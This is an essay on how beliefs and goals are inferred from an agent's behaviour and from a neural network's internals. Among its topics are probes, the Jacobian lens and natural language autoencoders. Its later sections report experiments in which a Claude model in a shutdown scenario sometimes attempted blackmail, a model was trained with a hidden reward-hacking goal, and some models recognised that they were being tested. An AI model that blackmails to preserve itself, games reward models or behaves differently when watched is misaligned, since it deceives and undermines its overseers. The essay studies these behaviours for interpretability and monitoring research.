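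Roughly, the method is to compare bets with the same prize. If the commuter would rather have £10 if a coin lands heads than £10 if it rains, he thinks rain is less likely than heads. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely sequences, so an observer can offer him £10 if any one of a chosen number of these sequences comes up. If he prefers the bet on rain to a bet on 204 sequences, but prefers a bet on 205 sequences to the bet on rain, his probability of rain is between 0.1992 and 0.2002. More tosses would narrow this range. If he stops taking umbrellas when the disutility of taking one reaches 2, the observer can then calculate that the disutility of getting wet is about 10.

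The theorem needs a very rich set of options. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* explains that every consequence must have a constant act, one that produces it in every state. Some of these acts are hard to imagine, such as one that gets the commuter soaked by rain on a dry day. This requirement is stronger than necessary. Gaifman and Liu's *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018) obtains essentially the same result with only two constant acts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*.

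The assumption that values do not depend on the state is harder to avoid. Suppose the commuter really thinks the probability of rain is 0.5, but £10 is worth only 0.4 times its usual value to him when it rains and 1.6 times when it is dry. The bet on rain is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 times the usual value of the prize. The coin tosses are independent of the weather, so the multipliers average out to 1 for bets on them. He therefore makes the same choices that led the observer to conclude that his probability was 0.2.

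Savage's axioms require an agent to rank consequences in the same order in every state, but multiplying the utilities in any one state by a positive number leaves that order unchanged. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that the unique probability therefore depends on assuming that a constant act has the same utility in every state. The axioms do not imply this assumption, and no choice could test it.

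Baccelli (2017), in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices. For example, the commuter may well have a preference between finding £10 on a wet day and finding it on a dry one, but nobody can offer him that choice because nobody controls the weather. If Baccelli is right, choices alone can't fully separate belief from desire, even in a perfectly rational agent.

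### What Jeffrey's theory leaves open

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory without constant acts, so it doesn't require anyone to imagine being soaked by rain on a dry day. An agent ranks propositions, for instance that it rains and he has an umbrella, and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities.

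The price is that preferences determine less. If P is an agent's probability and V its desirability, measured so that the world as a whole has desirability 0, one can replace them with

new P(X) = P(X) × (1 + cV(X))

new V(X) = V(X) / (1 + cV(X))

for any number c that keeps 1 + cV(X) positive for every proposition X. Suppose rain has probability 0.2 and desirability −4, while dry weather has probability 0.8 and desirability 1. With c = −0.25, rain gets probability 0.4 and desirability −2, and dry weather gets probability 0.6 and desirability about 1.33. The agent ranks every proposition exactly as before.

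In *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a contributor notes that extra conditions can make the probabilities unique again. One is that desirability has no upper or lower limit. Any c other than 0 would then give some sufficiently good or bad proposition a negative probability, which is impossible. Another is that the agent also judges directly which of two events is more probable. An observer would then need evidence of those judgements as well as of the agent's preferences.

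### Agents that make mistakes

So far the agent has always chosen the option it judges best, but real agents often do not. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divided an agent into a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into behaviour and includes all of the agent's skills, biases and errors. They assumed that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further observation could not help her.

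Even then, any goal fits the behaviour, given a suitable planner. The commuter might be a perfect planner whose goal is to do exactly what he does, scoring 1 for the action he takes in each situation and 0 for any other. He might instead have the opposite goal, losing a point for each action he takes, and be a perfectly bad planner who always picks the worst action available. Or he might have no goal, and a planner that would produce the same behaviour whatever goal it was given.

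The natural response is to prefer simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner, and argued that it does not exclude the absurd readings:

1. Any description of a goal and a planner that fits the agent also determines its behaviour, since one can run the planner on the goal.
2. A short instruction turns that behaviour into the goal of behaving in exactly that way.
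3. A planner that simply takes the highest-scoring action needs only a few lines of code.
4. The perfect planner whose goal is whatever it does is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest description that fits.

A sensible description also has an opposite that is about equally simple. Suppose the commuter is described as wanting to stay dry and planning fairly well. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds about two minus signs to the description. The commuter now wants to get wet, and goes wrong in exactly the situations where he previously went right.

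The argument assumes a programming language in which such operations are short. One could invent a language that expresses the sensible description in a single character, but that description would then be favoured because of the choice of language, not because of its simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann also suspect that the sensible description is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument from minus signs does not depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that one cannot tell a goal from its opposite by preferring the simpler description.

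Nobody believes that the commuter wants to get wet. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what is roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and say that people cannot have learned them from observation alone. Davidson's principle of charity is one such assumption. Knowing an agent's history may not be a substitute for these assumptions. A training procedure that rewards a system for its results would give the same reward to a good planner and to one that has the opposite goals and is perfectly bad at achieving them, because both do the same things.

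### Assumptions that restore an answer

Economists and computer scientists often infer goals from behaviour, which requires assumptions about the agent. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this work in both fields. Researchers in both assume that an agent maximises its total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less.

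Counting the unknowns shows why an observer needs assumptions to infer beliefs and desires from behaviour. Suppose an agent can be in three situations and has two actions in each. From its behaviour, the observer can learn three numbers, which are how often it takes the first action in each situation. But the observer has to find nineteen: six rewards, one for each action in each situation; twelve independent probabilities for what happens next; and one number for how much later rewards count.

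Even if we know an agent's beliefs and how it discounts future rewards, its behaviour doesn't fully determine its rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that behaviour determines rewards only up to an adjustment that depends on the situation. Suppose a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much, and we add 9 to a robot's reward for stepping into the kitchen and subtract 10 from its reward for whatever it does next there. The 10 comes one step later, so it counts for 9, the two changes cancel, and the robot behaves as before. If the robot stays in the kitchen, it gets another 9 and loses another 10 on the following step, so these changes cancel too.

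If the kitchen door starts to jam, however, the two versions can behave differently. The robot with the adjusted rewards still gets 9 for each attempt to enter and never loses the 10, so it may keep pushing at the door. An observer who had predicted the robot perfectly could therefore be badly wrong once its surroundings changed.

Rawat and Rust describe several assumptions that reduce the number of unknowns.

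| Assumption | What behaviour then reveals | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's beliefs match the actual probabilities | Its goals, if there are further limits on what they could be | The agent is misinformed |
| The agent's goal is known | Its beliefs, if there are limits on their form | It has another goal as well |
| The reward for one action in each situation is known | The rewards for all the other actions, if beliefs and discounting are also known | The assumed reward is wrong |
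| The agent has the same goal in two sufficiently different environments | Its rewards, up to a constant | Its goal changes with its surroundings |
| Several agents look different distances ahead | Their rewards and how they discount | They do not share the same goal |

In the most convincing example, researchers assumed that professional tennis players want to win the games they serve, and used the directions of their serves to infer how they think each direction affects their chances. Few people would question that goal, but it is much riskier to assume that one action in each situation has a known reward. Rawat and Rust point out that if this second assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the agent's behaviour perfectly but mispredict what the agent would do under other conditions.

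Models of behaviour often allow for mistakes by treating them as random, with worse actions less likely. This works badly when the mistakes are systematic. If the commuter keeps forgetting his umbrella, such a model may imply that he does not mind getting wet. Modellers can instead include a particular bias, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate it together with the agent's preferences, which helps if they have chosen the right bias.

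Strong assumptions can still be useful. Researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and reported that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. For recommending routes, it may not matter whether a driver avoids a road because she dislikes hills or because she wrongly believes it is slow, as long as the roads stay much the same.

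### What a competent agent's behaviour reveals

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked what remains uncertain under generous assumptions. They assumed that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, that the agent always takes the action it thinks best, and that the agent is right about the effects of its actions in a familiar environment.

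One example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. Doctors want to know which it would choose for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two sets of beliefs about how the treatments work fit everything the system has seen and done, but they imply different choices for these new patients.

| Patients | Beliefs | Treatment A succeeds | Treatment B succeeds |
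|---|---|---|---|
| Without the second drug | Either set | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| With the second drug | One set | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| With the second drug | The other set | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

The system would choose treatment B for the new patients if it held one set of beliefs and treatment A if it held the other, but its behaviour so far doesn't show which set it holds.

The uncertainty is sometimes smaller. Bellot and colleagues derived exact conditions under which an observer can rule out an action in a new environment, and showed that seeing the agent perform competently in several environments narrows the possibilities. They also found limits on what an observer can learn about how the agent views its own decisions. Suppose the agent considers a decision fair if it thinks the outcome would have been equally good had the person belonged to another group. The agent's behaviour will always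 be compatible with the belief that a decision is fair, so no amount of observation could show that the agent believes it is unfair.

Beliefs about harm are easier to narrow down. Here, treatment B counts as harming a patient if he would have recovered with treatment A but does not recover with B. Given the success rates for ordinary patients, the observer can infer that the system believes B harms somewhere between none and two in five of them.

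These results concern agents that behave the same way whether or not anyone is observing them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that proofs in this field typically assume this, and that the assumption fails for a system that can recognise when people are evaluating it.

### Building a policy graph

Observers of an opaque agent can also guess its desires first and then check them against its behaviour. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind that does not require access to the agent's program or training rewards.

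The explainer first chooses predicates, which are simple descriptions that are true or false of a situation. For a robot that lays the table, they might include "is holding a plate" and "is at the table". Two situations count as the same state if the same predicates are true of both.

She then watches the robot and counts how often it takes each action in each state, and which state follows. From these counts she builds a policy graph, with a point for each state and arrows showing the probabilities of moving between them. She assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state, not on how the robot got there.

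Next she proposes a desire, which consists of a set of states and an action that would fulfil the desire in them. For the desire to lay the table, the states are those in which the robot is at the table holding a plate, and the action is putting the plate down. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure the robot's intention in any state by the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire.

Suppose that the robot, when at the table with a plate, puts it down 90 per cent of the time and otherwise wanders off for good. Its intention there is 0.9. When it is in the hall with a plate, it goes to the table 50 per cent of the time, stays in the hall 30 per cent, and abandons the plate on the stairs 20 per cent. If I is its intention in the hall, then

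I = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × I

so I is 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64. In a larger graph, the method works backwards from the states where the robot can fulfil the desire, and ignores contributions that are too small to matter.

Finally, the explainer sets a threshold and attributes an intention only where its probability reaches that threshold. Suppose she has observed the robot at 1,000 moments. It was in the hall with a plate at 300 of them and at the table with a plate at 150. At the other 550 it was elsewhere, and the probability of the intention was below 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, she can attribute the intention at 45 per cent of the moments, and the robot goes on to fulfil it in about 73 per cent of those cases. If she raises the threshold to 0.7, she can attribute it at only 15 per cent of the moments, but the robot fulfils it in 90 per cent of those cases.

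To say what the robot intends, the explainer uses the graph to list the desires that reach the threshold. She can explain an action if it raises the probability of fulfilling one of them. For example, walking from the hall to the table raises it from 0.64 to 0.9. To say how the robot will fulfil the desire, she follows the most promising path through the graph.

### Cooks and waiters

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents make onion soup. An agent has to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, scoop it into a dish and deliver it. The predicates described what each agent was holding, how full the pot was, the direction of the important objects and where the partner was. The researchers built the graphs from 1,500 games of up to 400 steps, and proposed three kinds of desire: to put the first onion in a pot, to add another and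 to serve the soup.

In a cramped kitchen, two agents that had learned to play together scored 388 points on average. With a threshold of 0.5, the graphs showed that they had divided the work completely, with one cooking and the other serving. Another agent and its partner, an imitator of human players, scored 251 points and divided the work less strictly. An agent acting at random very rarely fulfilled the desires. The method could therefore distinguish organised from random behaviour and identify each agent's job, even though training had rewarded both partners equally for every delivery.

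A small change in the threshold can also determine whether behaviour is explained, as it did for the imitator's partner. In one common state, the partner was holding a dish in front of a finished pot. The probability that it would serve the soup was 0.505, so its behaviour could be explained as intending to serve at a threshold of 0.5, but would have been left unexplained at 0.51. The researchers found that the probability was low because the imitator was close to the dishes and might be about to take one, in which case the partner often left the serving to the imitator.

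An intention in this sense is a forecast, so it does not distinguish an agent that is trying to serve soup from one that merely tends to end up serving it. An agent that tried hard but nearly always failed would get a low score. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that some agents may have no explicit intentions, and judge an attribution by whether it is useful, reliable and easy to understand. They therefore put prediction first, though they express the forecasts in terms that people ordinarily use to interpret one another.

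### The explainer's vocabulary

The method can find only intentions that the explainer has thought of and can express in her predicates. In another kitchen, one agent could reach neither the pots nor the serving area, and had to pass ingredients to its partner over a counter. The two agents that had learned together scored 395 points there, so the one behind the counter must have been passing ingredients regularly. But the researchers found no intentions in that agent and left it out of their results. None of the desires they had defined was to hand something over, and no predicate described facing an empty counter.

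An attribution can also be wrong because the model behind it omits relevant facts. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that the goals such a model infers can partly reflect people's beliefs and constraints. For example, a commuter who drives because his station has no lift may seem to dislike trains.

A computer can choose the predicates by finding distinctions that separate situations in which the agent acts differently, but the results may mean little to people. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in the earlier paper *Intention-aware policy graphs*, give the example of "sugar high" and "sugar low", divided at an arbitrary point. They prefer to have the explainer look for states in which the agent has no apparent intention and propose new desires or predicates for them.

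This would help with a table-laying robot whose explainer had forgotten about cutlery. It would help less if the agent did something new, because a policy graph cannot explain an action that nobody has observed. It would also be difficult with the household assistant that heated an empty dining room at six. If the explainer's predicates covered only the time, the temperature and who was in the room, the assistant would seem to have no reason for heating the room on some Saturdays and not others. The explainer could tell that her predicates left something out, but she would have to think of the dinner guests herself or find some trace of them inside the assistant.

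## Reading beliefs and goals inside a neural network

An explainer who cannot work out why the assistant heated the dining room could look inside it for a representation of the dinner guests. She would not need to if an agent's behaviour settled what it thinks. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that it does not, using the example of a machine that converses only by looking up its replies.

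The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagined programmers picking out every conversation in which one side always replies sensibly and storing them in a machine. When a judge types an opening sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with it and prints the second line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that starts with those three lines and prints the fourth.

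This machine would converse for an hour as well as its programmers. Block thought it would still have the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. If he is right, whether a system thinks depends on how it produces its replies, so two systems could give the same replies to anything a judge might type even though only one of them thinks.

Nobody could build Block's machine or a complete table of chess moves, but a language model could answer some questions as Block's machine would, by retrieving a stored answer. It may complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8" because it stored that answer during training, or because it worked out that the animal is a spider. Asking about less familiar animals would show whether the model can work out such answers, but not how it produced "8" here.

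### A log of thoughts

Much research on neural networks tries to find out which concepts are active in them. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that people also need to know a system's propositional attitudes, such as its beliefs and goals. If the concepts of killing and of humans are active, the network might represent killing humans or not killing them. Even if people know the whole proposition, they also need to know the system's attitude to it, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has starting a war as its goal. Chalmers calls the attempt to find these attitudes propositional interpretability.

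Chalmers compares this project with radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter could use only the speaker's behaviour, whereas David Lewis allowed her every physical fact about the speaker, which nobody has for a human being. Chalmers adds computational interpretation, which starts from a system's structure, parameters, activity, inputs, outputs and history, along with any relevant facts about its surroundings. Engineers can mostly look up the facts about the system itself.

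He wants researchers to build a thought log, a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, part of it might look like this:

| Attitude | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | To win this game |
| Judgement, with probability 0.8 | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | To move the queen to f8 |
| Action | Moves the queen to f8 |

No log of a system's attitudes could be complete, because someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or Paris is in Spain, and any other claim could replace the one about Paris. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most important ones. He would also like logs to include the system's reasons for an attitude and the mechanism behind it.

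Chalmers admits several larger difficulties. Nobody has a complete theory of what gives an internal state its content. Most existing theories appeal to what the state correlates with (information) or what it causes (use). Contents may also depend on the system's surroundings, as the Twin Earth example suggests, so someone who knew everything about the network might still lack facts needed to identify them. A sophisticated system might also find ways to evade the log. Chalmers thinks the project will take a long time but that partial progress is possible.

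To avoid arguments about whether AI systems have minds, he also allows "generalised" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. Bennett would object that a log of a thermostat's goals adds nothing to the rule about 66 and 70 degrees. This objection is fair for thermostats, but it does not apply to a system that no simple rule describes.

### What a log could leave out

Two systems can have identical logs and still work differently. Suppose two household assistants both want the dining room to be warm by eight, judge that the heater must go on at six, and switch it on. One calculated the time from the size of the room and the weather, while the other has only learned that heaters go on two hours before dinner. If the host moves the dinner to a small study, only the first will start later.

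We could see the difference in a log that recorded mechanisms, but finding the mechanisms is most of the work. Chalmers accepts that a description of a system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better than a description of its attitudes. Like McCarthy and Dennett, he defends describing attitudes because people find such descriptions easier to follow and because they capture generalisations that the algorithm leaves out. He also thinks that attitudes can explain why the system acted.

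Propositions may also be the wrong unit for describing what a model represents. A map represents a great deal at once without dividing it into sentences. A language model may flatter its users without representing flattery, so logging flattery as a goal would be a mistake. If a model's answer depends on how someone words the question, it seems wrong to say either that the model has the belief or that it lacks it. Chalmers would count maps as generalised attitudes and treat answers that vary with wording like people's in-between beliefs. These extensions are reasonable, but they would make the log less tidy than the entries for the chess program.

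*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, sets out a further problem for interpretationists. If several incompatible sets of attitudes make equally good sense of a system, an interpretationist has no single sequence of beliefs and desires to record, so the log's contents will depend on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or justify stricter constraints on interpretation.

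Looking inside a network rules out some rival interpretations of its behaviour, but not all. Armstrong and Mindermann's commuter might want to stay dry and plan well, or want to get wet and always choose the action least likely to achieve that. Suppose a robot behaves just as he does, and engineers find that it computes a number that rises with the chance of getting wet and always takes the action for which this number is lowest. They have learned that the robot compares its options, which Block's machine does not. But they could still interpret the number either as something the robot wants to minimise and does, or as something it wants to maximise but always minimises.

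They can rule out the second description only by making the same charitable assumption as an observer of behaviour. Looking inside the robot would not rule out the swapped readings of Quine and Putnam either, because swapping what its states refer to leaves every number in it unchanged.

### How a probe works

Researchers often look for information in a network with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one thing from the network's internal activity. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each one. A series of layers revises this list, and the last layer scores every token that might come next. The list at a particular token and layer is called an activation.

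To train a probe for whether guests are coming, a researcher collects activations from many texts and labels each one according to whether guests are coming in that text. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant. It then turns the total into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−total))

Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The researcher then tests the probe on activations held out of training, preferably from different kinds of text, to check whether it has only learned to detect the word "dinner".

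Suppose for simplicity that each activation contains only two numbers, and the second is 1 when guests are coming and 0 when they are not. A probe with weights of 0 and 10 and a constant of −5 gets a total of 5 when guests are coming and −5 otherwise. These totals correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007 that guests are coming, so the probe is almost perfect. But if the assistant switches on the heater whenever the first number is above 2, regardless of the second, the probe has found information that the assistant does not use for this decision.

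The researcher can discover this by changing the second number from 1 to 0 while keeping the first at 3. The heater still comes on, so it does not depend on the second number, even though the probe showed that the activation carries the information.

Some early probes passed this sort of test. In a 2023 experiment that Chalmers describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read from its activity which pieces were on which squares. They then altered the activity to represent a white piece on square e4 instead of a black one, and the network made moves that suited a white piece there. By 2024, other researchers could combine probes for names and countries to read simple propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy.

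These methods work only for propositions that the researcher has chosen in advance, and only if she knows when they are true. They are harder to apply to goals because, although she can label texts by whether guests are coming, she would need to know the system's goals before she could label its activations by them.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

A state can carry information and affect behaviour without being much like a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions for calling a model's internal representation of truth belief-like:

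- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right on subjects where one would expect the model to know the truth.
- **Coherence.** Its verdicts fit together. If it gives "the heater is on" a probability of 0.9, it should give "the heater is not on" about 0.1.
- **Uniformity.** It represents truth in the same way across different subjects, such as geography and cooking.
- **Use.** What the model does depends on it.

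In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-J completes "The Eiffel Tower is in". They disrupted its activations for the tower's name so that it no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations in different layers to see which would bring the answer back. Certain activations in a middle layer mattered most, apart from those in the last layer before the output. Researchers can also alter that middle layer so that the model answers "Rome", and it then advises people who want to see the tower to fly there.

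The state was accurate before the alteration, and the advice about flights shows that the model uses it. Coherence is more doubtful. The altered model did not name the Eiffel Tower when completing "Rome has a tower called". This is weak evidence of incoherence, because a coherent model might name another tower in Rome. But Chalmers reports that the method seems sensitive to particular words, with "cheese" and the French "fromage" handled separately, which suggests that it is not revealing robust concepts. The method also tests one fact at a time, so it can't show uniformity. The model has a state that links the tower to Paris and guides part of what it writes, but calling this state a belief would require evidence of coherence and uniformity.

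### What a model is ready to say

More recent experiments test much more thoroughly which internal states a model uses and what it uses them for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied Claude, the family of language models that their company, Anthropic, develops. They searched for internal states that a model could put into words, then tested whether it also reasons with them. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that people are conscious of the small part of the brain's information that many of its processes can use at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences.

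They began by calculating how a tiny change to an activation would affect the last layer, both at that token and at later ones. The effect varies from one text to another, so they averaged it over a thousand texts to find what the activation generally disposes the model to say. If h is an activation, the average effect is a table of numbers, J:

J = average of (change in last layer / change in h)

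Multiplying J by h estimates how h will affect the last layer, and the model's final step converts the result into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens form a list of words that the model is, in effect, ready to output. The method is called the Jacobian lens because mathematicians call a table like J a Jacobian.

For every token, the lens also identifies a direction, a pattern of activity that tends to make the model output that token now or later. Typically about 25 of these directions are active at once, and together they account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the activity the J-space.

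When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence about the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant. If the model had only stored "8" as the ending of that sentence, it would have had no "spider" representation to replace.

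They repeated the experiment on 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step. The model's top answer changed to match the replacement in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Replacing the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than replacing the answer directly. This suggests that the model used the concept before it had the answer, and that the effect did not come from a trace of "6" already present in the "ant" direction.

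The model could also use a single direction to answer several kinds of question. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" one changed Sonnet 4.5's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They failed most often when the original concept had barely shown up in the lens. Either the model was not using the J-space for those questions or the lens had not found the right direction.

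For 90 questions, the researchers then built an ordinary probe for the unspoken concept, without using the lens. They split the probe's direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part separately.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens directions | 60% |
| The part of the probe inside the J-space | 61% |
| The rest of the probe | 28% |
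| The rest of the probe, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The part inside the J-space made up about 10 to 15 per cent of what the probe found, but it accounted for nearly all of the effect on the answers. The rest carried information about the concept, but the model hardly used that information for these questions except through the J-space. The probe's accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

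### Saying French and writing Spanish

In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. When they asked for a famous author in the same language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. Over eight passages, the replacement nearly always changed the answers to such questions and hardly ever changed the continuation.

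The model says the passage is French but writes as if it were Spanish, so it is hard to say which it believes. An observer would attribute a different belief to it depending on whether they asked it or watched it write. The simplest explanation is that several states carry information about the language, and the researchers changed only the one the model uses to answer questions. Normally these states match, so one attributed belief fits everything the model does. The experiment shows that they can differ, and a log based on the J-space alone would then be wrong about part of the model's behaviour.

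Sometimes the model uses information that is not in the J-space. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right places, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with people whose brain damage leaves them unaware of an object they can still locate by guessing.

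When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten most active directions in the J-space at each token, over a wide range of layers, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero. The J-space therefore seems to matter most when the model has to work something out and then use the result. However, they cannot predict whether a given task depends on it.

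### Reading suspicions and goals

The lens can also find states relevant to how a model will behave towards people. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that the same executive plans to shut it down. While the model read the emails, words such as "leverage" and "survival" appeared in the lens, along with "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" and ran the test again. The share of runs in which the model said the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none.

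This is good evidence that recognising the scenario as artificial helped to prevent blackmail. It is weaker evidence that the model specifically believed somebody was testing it, because the removed directions included those for "fake", "sham" and "mock", which a model might also need to recognise a forged email or a bad argument. In most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds, so suspicion was not its only reason for behaving well.

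To look for goals, the researchers used a model that others had deliberately trained to have a hidden goal. The model tried to get high scores from the programs that rate responses during training by exploiting their supposed biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens just as the model began to answer, even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in an otherwise similar model without this training.

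The list does not capture the distinctions Chalmers draws. It contains "reward" but does not show whether the model wants a reward, expects one or has merely learned that rewards exist. Researchers could interpret the list because they knew how the model had been trained. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens gives a collection of concepts without showing how they fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" are easy to combine, but the meaning of "human", "harm" and "prevent" would depend heavily on how they were arranged.

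They also warn that the lens is not a complete monitor. A harmful habit that training had made automatic might bypass the J-space, as the line breaks did, and no one can make sense of some of the lists. Most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic's own models, although *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on a model anyone can download. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) had several rounds of discussion with one of the work's authors before commenting on it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and the work changed partly in response to their questions.

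### Turning activations into sentences

Sentences can express relations that a list of words cannot. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in English, and a shortened copy to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The first copy received a greater reward when the reconstruction was closer to the original activation. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, and this training method doesn't require one.

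They measured success by comparing the error with that of always guessing the average activation:

score = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. Their systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. They suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

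The researchers also tested a description by editing it. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit and carrots. They changed these to a mouse and cheese, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and about half the time it switched to the mouse, though some of the results were odd.

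The descriptions also contain invented details. For a passage about a royal dynasty, a description might name a king who does not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across several neighbouring tokens.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is more basic than occasional inventions. The training rewards a description that lets the second copy identify the activation, and a false description can do that. At Grandy's party, Paul's friends would know whom he meant by "the man with a martini", even though the man was drinking water. Similarly, the words "the user is Russian" might reliably identify an activation that does something quite different in the model.

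An intervention is a better check because its result does not depend on how well the description reads. But Šekrst and Geld point out that even a successful intervention does not settle which attitude the model has. In one experiment, changing "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalised" in a description changed the model's choices. The altered state might have been a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency to choose certain numbers, any of which would produce the same change. They are right about this single experiment, but further tests could help distinguish these possibilities, since a belief about rewards ought to affect the model's statements about the rules as well as its choice of numbers.

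Researchers have since tested whether descriptions of a model's activations contain information that the model does not give when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and texts whose authors differed in age, native language or historical period. When asked about these differences in 32 ways, the model nearly always answered more accurately after reading descriptions of a few of its own activations than after reading the text itself. The activations therefore seem to carry information about authors that the model fails to report. As with probes, this does not show whether the model uses that information.

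Training a new translator for every version of a model would be expensive. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a translator trained on the original model still worked on lightly retrained versions, with little loss in reconstruction quality. This could make it easier to check whether further training has changed what a model represents, but the translator might describe new states in terms that suited only the old ones.

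### Concepts without a human word

An agent may represent concepts that no human language has a word for. The Jacobian lens would have trouble with these because it can identify only concepts that a single token can express. Even "prompt injection", the term for instructions hidden in a text to mislead a model, shows up as two separate words that the reader has to put together. A translator that writes whole sentences can describe a concept at greater length, but it still has to use English. The reconstructions in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments left between 20 and 40 per cent of the variation unexplained.

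Much of this unexplained part could be bookkeeping, or something that a better English description would capture, rather than alien concepts. Researchers faced the same uncertainty in 2024, when they broke down the activity of an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet, into 34 million components. Just under half seemed to have a meaning people could recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The others may have been noise, combinations of familiar ideas, or concepts that nobody has thought of.

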